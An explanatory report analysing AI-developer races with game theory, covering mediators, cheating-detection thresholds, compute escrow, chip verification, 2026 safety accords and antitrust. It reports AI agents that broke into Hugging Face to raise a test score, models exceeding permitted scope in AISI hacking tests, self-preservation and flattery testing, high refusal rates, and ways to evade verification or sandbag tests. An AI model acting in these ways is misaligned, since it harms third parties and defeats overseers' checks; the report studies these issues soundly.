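The prisoner's dilemma best fits near-term product safety, at least where law and customers exert little pressure. A faulty model mainly harms its users and the public, and only part of that harm comes back to the company, while an early release can win customers at once. Companies still have reason to prefer joint caution, because accidents can damage the whole industry's reputation and bring heavier regulation. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* suggests that they might even welcome severe penalties if nothing less would restrain their competitors. If almost none of the harm reached the companies, they would be in a deadlock game instead, and only outside pressure would make them sign a safety agreement.

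Most recent models suggest that developers facing catastrophic risk are in an assurance game if their leaders believe the danger is large. A company whose leaders put the risk at 1% could be in a prisoner's dilemma while a rival that put it at 20% was in an assurance game. Companies' public statements can't settle which game they are in, because developers in either game would gain from an agreement that bound them all.

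The agreement among these models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In RAND's model, the forum post's, and Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger comes from the first or most advanced system, and a second racer adds little or nothing directly. That assumption almost rules out chicken by itself. In Gan's scenario, described in the previous section, a follower racing alone adds little to the probability of catastrophe, but a leader that joins it nearly triples that probability. If catastrophe were bad enough, the leader there would rather pause than race against a racing follower. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so chicken remains possible, and it is the game in which the mediator does worst. The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game matters much less for the mediator, because in both of them committing is never worse than releasing.

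### When developers cannot see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance can make a race safer. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but a team that knows nothing has less to gain from cutting it. When enmity is low, disaster can be less likely if both teams know everything than if each knows only its own capability.

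Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain when developers can respond to each other. If a company's internal model stays hidden until release, the company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. With their illustrative profit and discount rates, a constant disaster rate of 0.9 rather than 0.6 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Above the middle range, restraint can survive any delay. Secrecy helps in Armstrong's model because each team chooses once and cannot retaliate, so a team can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

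Poor monitoring also makes it harder for companies to stop once they have started. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals do, but when they cannot monitor each other perfectly, they fall into a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give way. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes random audits that catch a defector 80% of the time, combined with shared safety research that becomes more valuable as more developers join. But his argument that cooperation would last relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, so it does not show that these audits would be enough.

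The mediator's original plan requires less information because its response depends only on who has signed. A developer can sign without revealing how advanced its model is or learning anything about its rival's. But it will still use its private knowledge to decide whether to sign. Suppose A knows it is far enough ahead to expect a payoff of 5 from a joint race instead of 1, while joint holding is still worth 4. A is in deadlock and will refuse to sign, even though B believes both are in a prisoner's dilemma. B loses nothing by signing alone, but neither developer is cautious.

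## Can safety testing and computing power be placed in a mediator's hands?

In the theory, a developer that has committed to a mediator can no longer release its own model, but under most real commitments it still could. A developer can sign a contract that gives an outsider the final say over a release, yet keep the model on its own computers and employ the people who know how to launch it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, point out that in many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a company to do what it has promised, so a developer could release the model anyway and pay damages for breaking the contract.

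To commit in the theory's sense, a developer has to give up something it would need to defect. Handing over the model is unlikely to work, because the developer can keep a copy. Computing power is more promising, since a chip in the mediator's data centre can't also be in the developer's. A developer can't hand over what its researchers know, and they can still have new ideas while they wait.

### How often the mediator must catch cheating

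If a developer can still defect after signing, it has an option that the theory leaves out, which is to sign and cheat. Suppose A and B have both signed and the mediator is holding both models, but A could secretly put its model to use. Let *p* be the probability that the mediator catches A if A cheats, and *q* the probability that it wrongly accuses A if A is honest. After an accusation, the mediator releases B's model, and both developers get the payoff for joint release, P. If B is honest, A expects:

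- from holding: (1 − *q*)R + *q*P
- from cheating: (1 − *p*)T + *p*P

Holding is at least as good as cheating if

*p* ≥ ((T − R) + *q*(R − P)) / (T − P).

In the running example, the right-hand side is (2 + 3*q*)/5. The mediator must therefore catch at least 40% of cheating if it never makes a false accusation, and 46% if it accuses an honest developer 10% of the time.

False alarms about B make the agreement less valuable but do not change A's threshold, because they would end the agreement equally often whether or not A cheated. If any alarm ends the agreement for everyone and each honest developer faces a 10% risk of a false alarm, two developers expect 3.43 each instead of 4. Ten developers with the same payoffs for joint holding and joint release would expect about 2.05 each.

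A detection rate of 40% is enough only if A is certain that B is honest. If B is cheating, an honest A gets 1 when the mediator notices and 0 when it doesn't, while A would always get 1 by cheating too. With a detection rate of *p* and no false alarms, A should stay honest only if it thinks the probability that B is honest is at least (1 − *p*)/(4*p* − 1).

| Share of cheating the mediator catches | Confidence A needs in B's honesty |
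|---|---|
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 9% |

Above the threshold, the developers that have signed are in an assurance game. Signing also now carries a risk, because a developer whose rival signs and cheats can end up with less than the payoff of 1 it would have got by releasing. Young's proposed random audits, which would catch a defector 80% of the time, would leave room for much mutual suspicion.

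These figures assume the mediator reacts before the cheater gains anything. If a cheater keeps enough of its lead to get 3 even when caught, the threshold with no false alarms rises from 40% to 67%. If it gets more than 4 when caught, even certain detection would not deter it.

Repeated checks are more likely to expose a cheater, but also more likely to wrongly accuse an honest developer. If each check has a 16% chance of exposing a cheater, three independent checks during a hold have a 41% chance. If each also has a 5% chance of a false accusation, the chance of at least one is 14%, which raises the threshold to 49%.

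A developer can also choose how to cheat. Catching every unauthorised public release achieves little if the developer can get most of the same advantage in a way the mediator rarely notices.

### Coordinated pausing

Under the shared testing scheme that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023, each developer's most advanced models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the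 pause.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who runs it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | The results are public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
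| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest option to achieve and the least reliable. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but see the mutual auditor as close to the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept.

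The mutual auditor is also the version most like an acting mediator, but it only tells developers to pause, and they carry out the pause themselves. Their duty to pause depends on a failed test rather than on who has signed, which determines the mediator's plan. A developer that had signed a contract with the auditor might therefore have to pause while a rival that never signed carried on. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept the auditor's power only if their main competitors take part. A clause that kept each contract from taking effect until named rivals had signed would meet that concern, if competition law allowed it.

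If one failed test can pause every developer, developers can also use a pause to compete. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might do so dishonestly to delay its rivals. Under the mediator's plan, a developer that wants to stop its rivals must stop too, but this does little to deter a developer whose own model isn't ready.

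By autumn 2026, the developers had moved towards common standards but had not given an outsider the power to stop them. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

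The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch the group by early 2027, without government oversight. The group would support outside testing before deployment and accredit auditors. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language report, adds that the working group was still debating whether it should test models itself. As reported, neither arrangement lets an outsider hold back a release, so both are closer to voluntary pausing than to a mutual auditor. Required pausing looked even further off, because Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, saw little chance of US legislation before the end of the year.

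### When developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were about as good as OpenAI's best models at protecting hidden instructions, or slightly better, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. Anthropic's tests looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

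No release depended on the results, because both companies tested only models that were already public. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, before it published the findings, which did not cover the new model. The exercise still helps show what a mediator's tests would have to get right. In one set of attacks, the Claude models appeared weaker than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. If a release had depended on that score, those errors would have caused a false alarm.

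Another test used hostile prompts that people had developed against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said the Claude models could therefore be expected to do well on it. A fair joint test would need attacks designed against every signatory's models, and the developers would have to accept the test before they knew their scores.

Since then, outside bodies have run the same tests on different companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began one such evaluation in July 2026, telling models to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden marker. OpenAI reports that models from two developers sometimes went beyond the permitted scope. AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alaga and Schuett had warned that an evaluator could increase the risk by trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. A mediator that ran the tests would also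 have to contain the models.

### Ways around a test

Even if the mediator fully controlled the release of every model it tested, a developer could hide a better model and submit a weaker one, or pass the test with one version and sell another. Alaga and Schuett cite GPT-4, whose audited version differed from the one OpenAI deployed. The mediator could detect a later change by keeping a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, but the fingerprint would not reveal a model the developer never declared.

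Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer. Test results also depend on computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that giving AI agents more of it during an evaluation changes how capable they appear. A model could pass a dangerous-capability test because the mediator stopped it early, then show the dangerous capability when a customer pays for more computing power. Developers would have an incentive to argue for small computing budgets in the tests.

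Internal use is harder to deal with, because a developer can obey an order not to release a model and still use it to speed up its own research. If internal use gave a lone defector a payoff of 5 instead of 6, the mediator would have to catch it 25% of the time instead of 40%. But catching it would be harder, because there would be no launch to notice.

An evaluator with access to the company's records and staff could look for this kind of use. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

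A mediator could work under the same restriction, since rivals need only its verdict, although they would have to trust its independence. A more serious difficulty is that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still unsure which was right. METR was estimating how much AI was accelerating research, which is harder than checking whether a company had used a particular model. But a mediator would face similar ambiguity if it had to distinguish forbidden research from safety work or routine engineering, and a cheating company would have reason to make the evidence more ambiguous.

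### Computing power as a deposit

Training a leading model and serving it to millions of customers both take large numbers of specialised chips. Suppose developers did their largest training runs in a shared data centre that the mediator operated. The mediator would start the next round of runs only when every signatory's current model had passed the joint tests. If one developer withdrew, the mediator would start the others' runs at once. No developer would have to obey an instruction to pause, because the mediator would control when the runs started.

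The arrangement would bind a developer only if it had little computing capacity outside the pool. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a run that takes three months on all of a developer's chips would take 15 months if it kept 20% of them outside the pool, but only six months if it kept half.

Alternatively, developers could keep their own data centres and place part of their capacity in escrow. The mediator would control that part and withhold it for a fixed period from any developer it caught cheating. Alaga and Schuett mention a weaker form, in which cloud providers' terms of service would let them restrict access during a pause.

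Capacity that the mediator can withhold works like a deposit. If losing it costs a cheater *D*, the detection threshold becomes

*p* ≥ ((T − R) + *q*(R − P + *D*)) / (T − P + *D*).

With a deposit worth 5 in the running example, the mediator needs to catch cheating only 20% of the time if there are no false alarms, and 28% if it wrongly takes an honest developer's deposit 10% of the time. Without the deposit, the figures were 40% and 46%.

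The deposit also reduces the need for trust between the developers. Suppose B is cheating and there are no false alarms. A's expected payoff is *p* if it stays honest and 1 − 5*p* if it also cheats, because it may lose its deposit. Honesty is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/6. When *p* is above 20%, a developer that has signed does best to be honest whether or not its rival is. The deposit thus restores much of the theoretical result that was lost by allowing for hidden cheating.

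Money in escrow would have the same effect on these payoffs, but withholding chips also slows the cheater's next model, which directly reduces the lead that made cheating attractive. A mediator that only ran tests could respond to cheating by releasing the rival's model, but it would have nothing else to withhold.

### Checking what the chips are doing

If developers keep some chips outside the mediator's control, the mediator has to know how many there are and what they are used for. Verification schemes usually begin with a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies methods for enforcing international AI agreements, defines this as an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state the threshold as a total number of calculations or as a number per second. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations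 a second do about 10^25 calculations in a month.

Counting chips is easier than checking what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes physical inspections and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. Centres that could not carry out a large training run could then be exempt from further checks. The rest would have to show that they were doing permitted work, because shutting them down instead would also stop useful services.

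*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and forbidden calculations leave no distinguishing physical traces, so inspectors can't tell which are running by looking at the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checking jobs with workload certificates, which rely on security features in the chips. When a developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and where the computer will store the model, the training data and the users' data. The system's software can check that the model has the required properties, including its safety test results. The verifier must also confirm that the developer has not hidden or deleted certificates for other jobs.

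A mediator could narrow the search for hidden training by checking how much permitted work a company had done. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. If the mediator knew a company's total capacity and could confirm that 90% of it had gone to serving customers, at most 10% could have gone to secret training. The mediator would need to check the 90% carefully, because a company might invent customers or use inference to generate training data.

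Stopping everything except inference would also prevent useful safety research. IFP, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources to inference and new applications, or to research that makes the automation safer. The mediator would then have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible.

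Companies have begun to report some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Amodei wants to admit outside evaluators, who would monitor such figures, but the company would still control the chips.

Hardware limits would go further by preventing forbidden work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes programmable devices attached to AI chips that would enforce rules agreed between several parties and block disallowed functions. A developer whose chips had these devices would come close to committing in the theory's sense, since it could not use the chips to defect without defeating the hardware. The devices are still a proposal, and the same report suggests a US defence contract with the chip maker Nvidia to design them. *Verifying International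 Agreements on AI* notes that hardware vendors have tried to build part of the necessary protection before, but their attempts had exploitable vulnerabilities.

### What remains invisible

A threshold based on the size of a data centre misses work that a developer has split across smaller sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could in principle do as much work as the 10,000 chips above, and each might fall below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls progress in distributed training the central problem with exempting small sites. Some current chips designed for inference could also be used for training. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from its analysis and leaves open whether they could be used for violations.

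Smaller training runs also matter more than they used to. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing power used in training. Epoch AI explains that developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and further training in reasoning, which current rules often don't count. A mediator that measured only the largest run could miss much of what made a model dangerous.

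Chip counts also don't reveal better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same hardware. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore argues for comparing developers by how well their models predict text, as measured by perplexity, where a lower score means better prediction. He proposes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

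Progress measured this way can change speed abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would be more than two years away at the old pace but less than four months at the new one.

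Developers would also have to measure perplexity in the same way. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well overall but the second divides it into 30% more tokens, the second model's average logarithmic score per token will be 23% lower. Measuring the score per character on a shared text would remove this difference. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that even a perfect comparison would leave out the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

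A company could also make its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would give it infinite perplexity, so it would appear far below any capability limit. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and retrain the model to reveal what it could do. Larsen and colleagues support the limits if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

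Unused progress also builds up during a pause. If companies keep improving their algorithms while they hold back large training runs, the first to break the agreement can make a sudden leap, which raises T, the payoff to a lone defector. If T rises from 6 to 9 while the other payoffs stay the same, the detection threshold without a deposit rises from 40% to 62.5%. A mediator would therefore need better detection or a larger deposit the longer the pause lasted. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on algorithms as well, but such research gives a mediator much less to measure than a large training run does.

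### Which case is closer to the model?

Computing power can be placed in a mediator's hands more fully than testing can, because a mediator that operates the chips can carry out its plan without the developer's continued cooperation. This also closes part of the gap that testing leaves, since a developer that keeps a copy of its model still needs a great deal of hardware to train a much larger successor or serve the copy to millions of people. If the mediator controlled most of that hardware, unauthorised use would be limited to what the developer could do with its remaining chips. That could still include valuable internal research, particularly if a small amount of further training would make the model much better.

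A mediator that controls chips still needs tests to know when a model is safe. The two would work best together, with the mediator using joint tests to set the conditions for ending a hold and control over computing power to enforce the hold. For a single product release, inspections and a deposit might be enough, because a launch is hard to hide and the mediator needs to prevent cheating for only a few months. For a long pause in training, the mediator would need to control most of the industry's large clusters.

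Shared testing is easier to begin than shared control of computing power, because companies can open their models to an evaluator without rebuilding their data centres. A developer that gave a mediator control of its computing power would give up much more than one release decision, since the same chips train its future models and serve its existing customers. A mediator that could stop a dangerous training run could also stop the company from doing business.

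## How close do existing agreements come, and what does competition law allow?

By December 2026, no leading developer had publicly given an outsider the power to hold back its models, but several had made promises that resemble parts of the mediator's plan. We can compare these promises with that plan by asking whether a company's duty depends on others joining, who checks that the company keeps its word, who can act if it doesn't, and what happens to the others' duties if one company leaves.

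Under the mediator's plan, a developer has to hold back its release only if its rival has also signed. The mediator controls both releases, so no one else needs to detect or respond to a breach.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will test dangerous models and protect them from misuse. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to it.

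These clauses protect a careful company from the payoff of 0, as the mediator protects a lone client. They could also deter a rival that expects a quick response. Suppose a developer that releases first gets the lone defector's payoff (6 in the running example) until its rival responds, and the joint-release payoff (1) for the rest of the period. Releasing first is then better than holding, which has a payoff of 4, only if the rival takes more than 60% of the period to respond.

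But neither clause sets a deadline, and each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards fall short. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. A developer that holds back therefore has no assurance that its rival will keep holding back.

In its charter, OpenAI makes a different kind of conditional promise, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that OpenAI has not defined such a project or said how anyone would measure its progress. The charter's only guidance is that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Even a precise version of the promise would take effect late in a race and would reward the company furthest ahead.

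In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, which is closer to the mediator's plan. Felstead quotes the company's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These cover most of what a mediator would do, but nobody has yet taken on that role. Anthropic also said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a commitment.

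### The agreements of autumn 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 because of two developments. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

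Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Only the second step would bind competing companies to each other, and he warned that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

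He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If the companies slowed down together, they could gain that time without giving up their commercial position or the US lead.

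ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that his rivals responded favorably. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was among the industry leaders who said development needed to slow down.

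On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement with President Trump mentioned in the previous section. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
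- an internal team that checks that those controls work as intended
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the four layers are meant to establish whether a company's controls work, and none determines when a model must wait. Nvidia's signature might have mattered more if the Accord had covered chips, since a mediator could use control over chips to enforce a hold.

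Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories and some of the president's advisers disagreed about how much it had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as done. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) judged it in many ways a positive step that left questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

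Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was harsher. Duball quotes him arguing that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. His point about enforcement fits the theory, since promises alone do not change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies made further voluntary promises by accepting ten principles for responsible development, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes the principles in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

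In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Kaplan's December post for Anthropic addressed how to measure the capabilities that such limits would apply to.

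The second essay narrows the commitments that Anthropic might ask a mediator to enforce. In June the company had discussed a temporary pause, but by November Amodei considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Without a pause, a mediator would have to enforce a limit on the pace of development, which is harder to check than a complete stop.

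The table compares these commitments with the mediator's plan. It includes the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

| Commitment | Depends on others? | Who checks? | Who can act on a breach? | If one company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator's plan for two | Yes | The mediator | The mediator | The mediator releases the other's model |
| Loosening clauses in safety frameworks | Yes, on rivals' safeguards | Each company | Each company | Others may lower their safeguards |
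| Anthropic's June statement on pausing | Yes | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Anthropic could resume |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Outside evaluators | The company, though evaluators can report incidents | Others' promises stand |
| White House Accord | No | Company teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's board | Others' promises stand |
| Planned Standards Authority | Not announced | Accredited auditors | Not announced | Not announced |
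| Amodei's proposed legislation | No | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The government | No company could opt out |

Some voluntary commitments depend on what rivals do and others are checked by outsiders, but none has both features. So none gives a company the mediator's guarantee that it will not hold back alone. Outside checks would help more in an assurance game, because credible reports that rivals were holding back could be enough to make a developer do the same.

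Another reason Amodei thinks voluntary promises can work is a "race to the top", in which recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. In the running example, careful companies would attract better staff, so a company would lose less by being careful alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but doubts that it goes far enough, because a company has to stay near the front to set the example and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

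Within days of Anthropic's essay, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, which fits Amodei's account. But a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by holding back a finished model while rivals sell theirs, so OpenAI's promise is little evidence of whether companies would copy such a delay.

### The government's power over releases

The US government already has some of the power that these agreements lack. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for the government to have such a power. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to.

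That same month, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

A government that can stop a release does not have to rely on a developer to keep its promise. Unlike a mediator, it can also act against a company that never signed anything. In game theory, that makes it more like a legislature than a mediator. But it has no plan that covers rivals jointly. If the government holds back only A's model, A is no better off than if it had been cautious on its own. To produce joint caution, the government would have to hold back both models or neither.

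Developers would also need to know the rule in advance, as they know a mediator's published plan. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If a company can't predict when the government will intervene, or against whom, it can't rely on the government to restrain a rival.

The government also has its own interests. According to ABC News, the White House does not want the US to lose its edge over China, and Trump has pushed back against the idea of a slowdown. Mascellino writes that Trump also told reporters AI companies should police themselves. An administration with those aims might release models that a neutral mediator would hold back.

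The government could still use its legal powers to act more like a mediator. Companies might sign an agreement to withhold their models until they passed joint tests. The agreement would take effect only once every named rival had signed, and the government could then enforce it. Companies would join voluntarily but could not leave once their rivals were holding back. Without government backing, they would need a private third party, which competition law makes risky.

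### How a mediator can become the hub of a cartel

A cartel is also a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies agree to charge high prices, each gains by undercutting the other, and competition law relies on that temptation to break up cartels. If "hold" in the release table meant "charge the agreed price" and "release" meant "undercut", the payoffs could be the same. A mediator could then make price fixing self-enforcing with the same plan that would make developers cautious. The companies' payoffs do not show whether the public gains from their cooperation, so its legality has to depend on what they have agreed to do.

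In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

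Competitors can break this law without dealing with each other directly. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, one company (the hub) makes a separate agreement with each competitor (the spokes). These agreements become a cartel if the competitors also have an understanding among themselves, which lawyers call the rim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the retailer Toys "R" Us as the hub, and in 2000 an appeals court upheld the commission's finding that the retailer had organised such a conspiracy. Toys "R" Us had persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and the makers agreed on the understanding that their rivals would do the same.

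A mediator asks developers for much the same assurance. Each developer holds back because the others have agreed to hold back, and the published plan records this. If a contract with a shared auditor took effect only after named rivals had signed, that would be strong evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

Felstead considers a shared auditor with separate contracts easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. He also sees a deeper conflict, because the features that make a pause effective, such as commitment, notification, verification and penalties, would prove that an agreement existed.

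Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But the developers' lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation.

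Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If buyers could prove losses of 2 per developer and had an even chance of winning, each developer would expect to pay 1/2 × 3 × 2 = 3. In the running example, joint holding is worth 3 more to each developer than joint release, so the legal risk alone would cancel the gain from signing.

### What developers may do together

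Most safety work carries much less risk. Felstead lists joint testing, incident and near-miss reporting, sharing of safety methods, pooled computing power and common technical standards. Courts would probably judge these under the rule of reason, although the outcome would depend on the details of each agreement. A company that pauses on its own raises little concern, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, but a coordinated pause raises a harder legal question.

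Uncertainty about competition law can discourage even lawful collaboration. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason, since showing a rival an unreleased model also reveals commercial plans. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration even when it is demonstrably beneficial.

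Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate about exemptions implies. He says the existing routes vary in how much protection and oversight they provide.

One such route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects qualifying joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. In the example above, that limit would reduce each developer's expected cost from 3 to 1, so signing would still be worth 2 more than joint release. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would cover the research behind a joint test but probably not the hold that the test triggered. Felstead suggests amending the act to permit restrictions tied to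 a specific danger, with a time limit and a transparent review process.

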